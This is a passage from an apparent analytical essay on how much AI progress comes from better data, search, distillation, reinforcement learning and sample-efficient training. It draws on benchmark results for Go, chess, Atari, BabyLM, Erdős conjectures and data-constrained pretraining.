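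The result also casts some doubt on the 12-fold data gain. UltraFineWeb's makers selected pages that raise test scores, and the DataComp-LM classifier was trained to recognise good pages partly from examples of instructions and answers. Patel and Han did not fine-tune their models on the test tasks before comparing them, so some of the gain they measured may come from text that resembles the tests. Fine-tuning all the models on those tasks first might remove that part of the gain.

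*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests. Without the extra training, two tests ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When every model first trained on each test's own practice set, this rose to about 88%, and a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning predicted their scores afterwards. Much of a model's apparent strength on particular tests may therefore reflect what it had been trained on.

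The study covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters and doesn't repeat the comparison between older and newer ones. Nobody appears to have repeated that comparison for the leading models of 2026, whose weights are mostly private. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* is a public leaderboard based on the study's method, and Selen Erkan of Aleph Alpha describes a version that needs less compute because it leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten short vectors placed before the question. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, proves that under mild conditions equal preparation leads to a stable ranking by underlying quality, whereas ordinary tests give developers no stable strategy.

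### Distillation and synthetic data

The datasets in Patel and Han's experiment came mostly from people. Many current models also learn from other models through distillation. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger.

Distillation can teach more per token than ordinary text does. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a web page supplies one next token. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible token, perhaps 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney". The student then minimises

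loss = −Σ q × ln p

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Ordinary pretraining is the special case in which q is 1 for the token on the page and 0 for all the others. If a developer can see only the teacher's written answers, the student learns from those as ordinary text and loses the extra detail.

Synthetic data can include answers copied from another model, but a model can also rewrite web pages as textbook passages, invent exercises, or solve problems many times so that a checker can keep the correct solutions. The solutions kept can be better than the model's average output, so a frontier laboratory can benefit from synthetic data even when it has no better model to imitate.

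Distillation makes small models look as if they had learned very efficiently, even though their learning algorithm may be the same as before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about 3-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and attributes most of that fall to distillation from ever better models.

This matters when a company with little compute keeps pace with a rival. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the smaller companies train their models on larger companies' outputs, part of their apparent efficiency comes from those companies' training runs.

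### Whether better data count as better algorithms

One objection to treating data as a separate input is that someone has to invent the methods that produce good data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) is an example of algorithm design. Its tree-based filter, built from a language model's quality scores, improved results on eight tests compared with random selection of the same amount of text. Filtering counts here as a gain from data, but it is still technical progress, as one reader argued in reply to Millidge.

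Some methods don't fit either category. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the reply to Byrnes that listed untested techniques, counts "fill-in-the-middle" training as an algorithmic change. The developer moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so that a model that normally predicts the next token learns to fill gaps. This changes the order of the words in the training data but not the learning algorithm.

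A second objection is that making good data takes compute that isn't counted in the final training run. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while reading or writing a token takes about 2. Suppose a language model scores every page in a pool and the developer keeps a tenth of the text. The scoring model reads ten tokens for each one kept, so if it has 30% as many parameters as the main model, the filtering uses as much compute as the training.

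Developers usually avoid using this much compute by having a large model score a sample of pages and then training a tiny classifier to predict those scores. This kind of filtering takes little compute compared with training a large model, and the filtered data can be reused to train many later models. The objection is therefore weak when applied to ordinary filtering.

This objection is stronger against synthetic data. If a teacher with ten times as many parameters as the student generates all the student's training text, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. The total is about 4.3 times the compute recorded for the student, excluding the teacher's training. A measured efficiency gain of less than 4.3-fold would then save no compute overall, unless several students used the same text.

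*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) recommends that open projects make this split the norm, arguing that devoting heavy resources to data can match the best open models with much less training compute. Suppose a project follows this advice and matches a rival that used the same total compute entirely for training. Counting only the final training run would show a fivefold gain in efficiency, although the two projects used equal compute.

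Searching for good data can itself consume training compute. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), AI agents choose subsets of a dataset, and a fixed program trains a model on each submission. The agents can't change any training setting, so every improvement must come from the data they select. But they find that data with a search algorithm that requires repeated training runs.

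Patel and Han point out that better selection can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far. Better learning algorithms may not have this limit. Once developers reach it, further gains from data depend on new material, either synthetic or bought from human experts. Patel and Han's experiment does not estimate how much either would help.

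## Measuring what search contributes

Search can supply some of the new training data that developers need once they have selected the best data from the web. When researchers switch off search in a finished system, they measure only what search adds at run time. Much of the network's skill may still come from searches that ran during training.

### Switching search off in games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search uses both to explore promising sequences of moves before the program chooses a move.

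*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of the time. The network without search was rated 3,055. If these ratings are taken at face value, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

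Yet without search, the network was only about 90 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that used search to beat the European champion. Training had given the new network roughly the strength that an earlier network needed search to reach.

Search had a smaller effect in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor) and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program built on the same method), each with search switched on and off.

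| Program | Network alone, using its move probabilities | Network alone, using its estimates of who will win | With 400 search simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 440 to 480 points to the better version of each network. But Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. Better learning or more training compute could explain this. It is unclear which, because Leela's developers had not fully described how they trained this network.

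Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The transformer plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best.

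The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The transformer also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

The rating against people probably overstates the model's strength. Against other programs it was rated 2,299, perhaps because people resign lost games while programs play on and exploit mistakes. In the tournament it finished about 410 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. It also had some help from search. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, Stockfish could choose among them, because the model otherwise sometimes moved aimlessly and failed to finish the game.

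A network's design affects how much search it can replace. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes transformers that the Leela team adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela transformers play better than their own networks of similar size and use less compute.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and run-time search can replace each other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He saved copies of the networks during training and tested some with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9-by-9 board, a program with 10 times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the run-time search.

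Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute through run-time search than through training. His explanation for the result is that run-time search has to handle only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

Training also used search, since every move in the practice games came from a tree of 64 positions. The experiment therefore compares searching during the game with searching before it and storing the results in the weights, so this exchange rate doesn't show how much learning is worth compared with search.

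### How a network learns what search found

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats a cycle:

1. The network gives each move a probability. Suppose it gives a strong move only 10%.
2. The tree search explores that move, finds that it leads to good positions, and raises its probability to 60%.
3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, choosing moves in this way, and records the winner.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its predictions closer to the actual result.
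5. The improved network guides the next search, which can then find better moves still.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The second part is the loss used in distillation, but here the teacher is the same network with search added. DeepMind (2017) accordingly describes AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. It started from random play with no human games, and it beat the version that had defeated a world champion by 100 games to 0, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

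The network's rating of 3,055 depended on both learning and search. The network learned its moves from searches, and without training each search would have started again from random moves.

The learning also consumed a great deal of experience. The AlphaZero networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested had trained on 44 million games.

### Repeated sampling and open mathematics problems

A language model can search by making many attempts at the same problem, which is called repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

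1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

This is useful only if the developer can pick out the success, for example by running code against tests. Otherwise the model has produced 100 answers of which about two are right, and the developer can't tell which. The check must also be very reliable. If it wrongly accepts 2% of the bad attempts, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

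More attempts help less if the model's chance of success differs between problems. A model with an average success rate of 2% might always solve two problems in every hundred and never solve the rest, so further attempts would add nothing.

Results on unsolved mathematics problems are closer to this all-or-nothing case. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so a lucky guess could not count.

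Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol did not come from longer search. Astra costs about twice as much per token, and its two solutions cost $218 and $247, so each used less than half the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol could have used for $300. Astra may use more compute per token, though.

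Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
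| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | none |

Repetition was unnecessary for two of the conjectures, helped with three, and achieved nothing for the 56 in the last row. More search therefore produced more solutions, but the cost per conjecture solved rose from about $10,000 in the original run to about $44,000 across all the attempts.

Astra may still be able to solve the 56 conjectures despite these failures. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time. With a 1% chance, they would all fail 18% of the time. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts at any one conjecture would have a 63% chance of solving it and would cost $30,000 or more.

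Some failures may also be due to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof about another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The count doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger search budget.

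### How much reasoning models gain from longer answers

Reasoning models can search within a single answer by writing out a long chain of thought, in which they may try an approach, find an error and start again. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much this helps.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of o1, the first reasoning model, over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Across three tests and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

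The estimate depends on few data points and on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varied with the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely benefited.

A tenfold gain of this kind includes the effects of both the reasoning training and the longer answers. To separate them, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally.

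Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out a problem with this division in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers at least twice as long as its predecessor's, so some of the gain credited to training came from extra run-time compute. Ord used the same data to estimate how the two models would compare with answers of equal length.

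| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concluded that most of the gain came from run-time compute. But the split depends on which change is counted first, as it did with the credit for the transformer. Ord first counts the gain from training, with answers kept at their old length, and then adds the gain from longer answers. He also says that the training taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. If the older model had gained little from writing 30 times as much, counting length first would give nearly all the credit to training. His data don't include a test of the older model at that length.

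A cleaner way to remove search is to make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) noted that models' ability to solve problems this way seems to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. Run-time search can't explain this growth, but larger models might.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

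If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, the original model should catch up when sampled enough times. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this comparison in 2025 on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

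An example shows how both results can occur. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 60% and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 0.6 problems on average and the base model 0.04. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model solves only one, while the base model solves 1.7 on average.

Some of the base models' successes may have been lucky guesses. Answers to AIME, a mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. But Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning on hard problems by hand, and their programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

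Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even with very many attempts. This answers the objection about guessing only to the extent that the judge is reliable.

In ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued instead that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some tasks the original already did well, and there the trained model gained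 little or did worse when both had many attempts. This pattern could reconcile the two findings, since Yue and colleagues tested mainly on familiar kinds of problem. But Liu and colleagues started from a small model that had already learned from a larger reasoning model's answers, so their result might not carry over to frontier models.

Work from 2026, including *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, has moved towards the view that reinforcement learning can add ability. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that further reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute. It cites as examples many of the software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

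What counts as a "new ability" depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. A Go network that plays at random gives every legal move some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually play any game that AlphaGo Zero could. By that standard AlphaGo Zero gained no new ability, although it became far stronger than any human player. Making good solutions more likely can therefore be a large improvement, if search keeps finding better ones to learn from.

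Reinforcement learning can be an inefficient way to learn. If a model writes thousands of tokens and then receives only a pass or a fail, it gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. So it could greatly improve a model's abilities without improving sample efficiency in training.

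### Whether gains from run-time compute stay expensive

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every answer. Ord argues that progress will depend increasingly on run-time spending, because further reinforcement learning brings little improvement for what it costs.

His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's published charts. o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more run-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more run-time compute. The later model o3 followed a similar trend.

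Developers could make such increases at first because they used so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was true of Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord estimates that a gain as large as that between successive GPT generations would now take a million times more reinforcement learning. Citing Jones and a later Epoch AI study, he starts from 100 times more training compute being worth about 1,000 times more run-time compute, and his argument requires squaring the 1,000. But Jones's ratio is 15 times more run-time compute for every 10 times more training compute, which gives 225 instead of 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million, though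 even 50,000 times more reinforcement learning would be unaffordable for a model like Grok 4.

Each equal gain in these scores requires multiplying the compute, as it would for a program that simply tries more possibilities. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* therefore warns that o1's improvement is hard to distinguish from brute force on such charts.

Epoch AI's reply disputes both the slope and the lasting cost. OpenAI had removed the numbers from its original chart, and there were few points for estimating a slope. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much smaller scales than o1.

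Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell rapidly on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may look faster than it is, because small models trained on larger models' answers tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

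Ord mainly discusses the cost of reaching a new level of ability, and Epoch AI mainly discusses how that cost changes afterwards, so both could be right. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive while cheaper models quickly catch up with today's best.

The cost per task can rise even if a model isn't searching harder. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models have also begun to complete larger tasks, which would take more compute anyway. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research compared AI and human costs for the longest tasks that each frontier model completes half the time. The AI cost was roughly 3% of the human cost, and that share had not risen as models improved.

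The amount of run-time search needed to solve a fixed set of problems can fall sharply. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost nearly three times as much. More run-time search cannot explain this improvement, since the later model used far less written reasoning. Better learning could explain it, but so could larger models or training data closer to the test.

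## Experiments that limit the amount of training data

Researchers can rule out extra data as the cause of an improvement by giving every method the same amount. If a newer method then scores higher, sample efficiency has improved. These experiments are the most direct test of whether learning has become more efficient. But a newer method may get more from its data by using more compute on each example, so any reduction in data has to be weighed against the additional compute.

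### Two hours of Atari

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images. It practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. In 2020, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much stricter test called Atari 100k, which covers 26 games and allows 400,000 frames of each. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) equates this to two hours of human play. The agent chooses an action every four frames, so it gets 100,000 actions per game.

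Researchers put the games on a common scale:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) states that the human results come from professional players in the DQN study. A score of 100% matches those results.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2020) | about 40% | about 14% | Practice inside a learned model of the game |
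| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | Learned model and tree search |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | Larger network, more updates per action |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | Learned model, cheaper search, reuse of old play |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 157% | 71% | Practice inside a learned model |

The median is more reliable than the mean, because a few games can dominate the mean. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent that scores 400 gets a human-normalized score of 1,383%. This adds 53 percentage points to the mean.

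EfficientZero performed about as well as DQN had with 500 times as many frames. If their performance is treated as equal, the number of frames needed to reach that level halved about every nine months between 2015 and 2021. That is slightly faster than Dorner's estimate for Atari games, which was a halving every 10 to 18 months.

Learned models produced much of this gain. SimPLe learned to predict a game's next frames and then trained on its own predictions. EfficientZero predicts a compressed description of the game instead of the full image, and searches through possible futures much as AlphaGo Zero does. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* explains that EfficientZero's second version also reanalyses old play with its current network, so early experience becomes more useful later in training.

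BBF did not use a learned model. It made eight updates to its network for each action, while DQN made one update for every four actions. Training this heavily on little experience can leave a network stuck with what it learned first, so BBF periodically reset part of its network. Over the whole run it made about 800,000 updates, compared with DQN's 12.5 million, so it did not save frames simply by doing more updates in total. Each update took more computation, however, because BBF's network was larger.

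EfficientZero V2 still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports the best scores among agents that learn a model of the game, but its comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model for all the games averaged 110%, slightly below the 114% of STORM, an earlier agent. Training took about three and a half hours per game on consumer graphics cards, so a good score on this test doesn't require enormous compute.

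Byrnes questions whether imagined practice should count as efficiency. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games of chess against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. He adds that a person who replays a memory stops attending to the world, so replay takes up some of the two hours instead of adding to them. He accepts that such methods are useful where data are scarce and compute is plentiful. His objection limits what Atari 100k can show about people, but the methods still reduce the amount of real experience needed.

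Another weakness of the benchmark is that its games are deterministic. The same actions always have the same results, so an agent can benefit from memorising a sequence. The frame limit also does not cover any practice that developers used to tune their methods. In Freeway, where random play almost never earns a point, the DyMoDreamer team changed a setting to stop the agent from wandering at random. Strong agents still do badly in some games that require long exploration before any reward.

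### Language models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, asks participants to train the best language model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues chose this scale because children learn language from fewer than 100 million words (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

One of its main tests is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared the results:

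| Model | Training words | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | not applicable | about 90% |

ELC-BERT lets each layer draw on a weighted mix of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT trains one network on two tasks, predicting the next token and filling in hidden ones. Both did better when trained on 10 million words than a GPT-2 design did when trained on 100 million.

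Extra compute could explain some of this, because the first two contests allowed unlimited passes over the text, and more passes raised scores in 2024. The organisers then limited training to ten passes. For *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under that limit as a baseline. Its best version trained on 10 million words averaged 57.3 on the language tests, while GPT-2 averaged 55.4 with 100 million words and the same number of passes. GPT-BERT was also about a quarter of GPT-2's size, so it used roughly a fortieth of the compute.

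GPT-BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, which GPT-2 can't. But a version that predicted only from left to right scored 56.1. This saving must come from a better learning method or better training settings. It is hard to tell which, because the organisers describe their GPT-2 baseline as naively trained.

Progress was slower in 2025. The best new contest entry trained on 100 million words scored 58.4 on the language tests, while the retrained GPT-BERT scored 63.0. With 10 million words, a model trained by hiding the tokens that were hardest for it to predict scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT. Many teams presented text in order of difficulty, but Bazin and colleagues report that ordering by hand has not consistently helped. Among models trained only on text, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and score.

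Some of these small models match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but not on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They also do poorly on grammar that children rarely hear. On one test of forming questions, GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance.

The small models also lack reliable in-context learning, one of the most useful abilities of large models. Charpentier and colleagues found this when they wanted to test the small models by giving instructions in the input. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Better methods have therefore reduced the amount of text a model needs to learn grammar, but not yet the amount it needs before it can learn quickly from its input.

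### What repeated text is worth

The simplest way to exchange compute for data is to train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that four passes reduce the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much text. After that, each pass adds less. Their rule for the amount of fresh text that repetition can replace is

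effective text = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

where D is the unique text, r is the number of extra passes and R is the most that endless repetition could add, as a multiple of D. They estimated R at about 15 for every model.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that R falls as models and datasets grow. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Applying their fitted formula to models with 20 tokens of unique text per parameter gives:

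| Parameters | Value of four passes | Limit with endless passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 3.1 times the text | 5.0 times |
| 7 billion | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

The last two rows lie well outside the tested range, so they are only a rough guide. But if the trend continues, compute becomes a poorer substitute for text at the scale where laboratories might run short of text. Qin and colleagues also tried having another model paraphrase the text. For small models, this worked better than repeating it, but their formula predicts that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more.

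Too much repetition can also do harm, because the model begins to memorise its training text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff's formula can't represent this, and before fitting it his team removed most of the runs where this happened. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that a fixed supply of text limits both how large a model and how many passes over the text are useful. Larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer passes.

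### Pretraining with unlimited compute

These limits depend on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss reachable with unlimited compute. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and the best result was 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The largest models did best with over 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, a 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, lower than standard training had reached at any size, and loss kept falling as models got larger.

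Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so each may pick up different patterns. To express the savings, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Data saving in the largest runs | Estimated limit |
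|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Ensemble of such models | 3.8-fold | 5.2-fold |

Weight decay adds almost no compute to a training step, so part of the first saving is a true improvement in method. The second saving, a further 1.8-fold reduction in data, took about ten times the compute, because the ensemble had five models and each generally did best with twice as many passes over the data as a model trained alone.

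The ensemble also takes five times as much compute to run, although developers can avoid much of this through distillation. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one model with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar exponents for all the methods. In scaling-law terms, the new methods improve the constant but not the exponent. If so, the fivefold saving would also hold for much larger datasets, which is more optimistic than the estimates of Qin and colleagues. Neither team trained models large enough to settle the question.

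The same study reports a larger data saving, 17.5-fold, but part of it comes from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model on mathematical text, and an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed a single model trained on 73 billion. Smaller batches alone raised the average score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get that improvement.

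*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) supports the result on weight decay. In its scaling law, strong weight decay reduced the harm from excessive repetition by about 70%.

### A contest with 100 million tokens

In NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by the research company Q Labs, participants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and try to reach the lowest loss on new text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

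In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during one long run and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, instead of training every model from scratch. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. They used held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy.

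The paper gives the number of passes, so readers can estimate how much compute replaces a given amount of text. The last column compares each run with training a model of the same size for one pass over the fresh text that the developer would otherwise have to collect.

| Method | Total passes | Data saving | Compute compared with using fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 10-fold | 26 times |
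| q0 | about 56 | 10-fold | 6 times |
| q0 | 256 | 12-fold | 21 times |
| q0 | 960 | 12.9-fold | 74 times |

The true figures are higher because the last column leaves out the extra work of learning from earlier copies. A developer with enough fresh text might also choose a smaller model.

The table shows both kinds of progress. The better algorithm reached the same tenfold saving with 4.6 times fewer passes. Beyond that point, more compute added very little, since nearly four times as many passes raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. These savings aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, whose baseline already used repeated text and the best model size. Q Labs measured its savings against nanochat, the small open project that Byrnes used in his cost estimate.

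Some savings in data don't require more compute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model to predict patterns generated by simple random rules. The patterns contained no language, but the model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training on about 160 million tokens of patterns helped more than training on 1.6 billion extra tokens of web text. The model seemed to have learned to infer a rule from its input, which is also useful for reading.

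The same post describes a method that needs more compute, which Yang and colleagues (2025) tested on models with up to 6 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. They trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added those documents to the training data. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. It is one of the few tests of such methods near commercial scale.

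### Why the largest systems rarely use these methods

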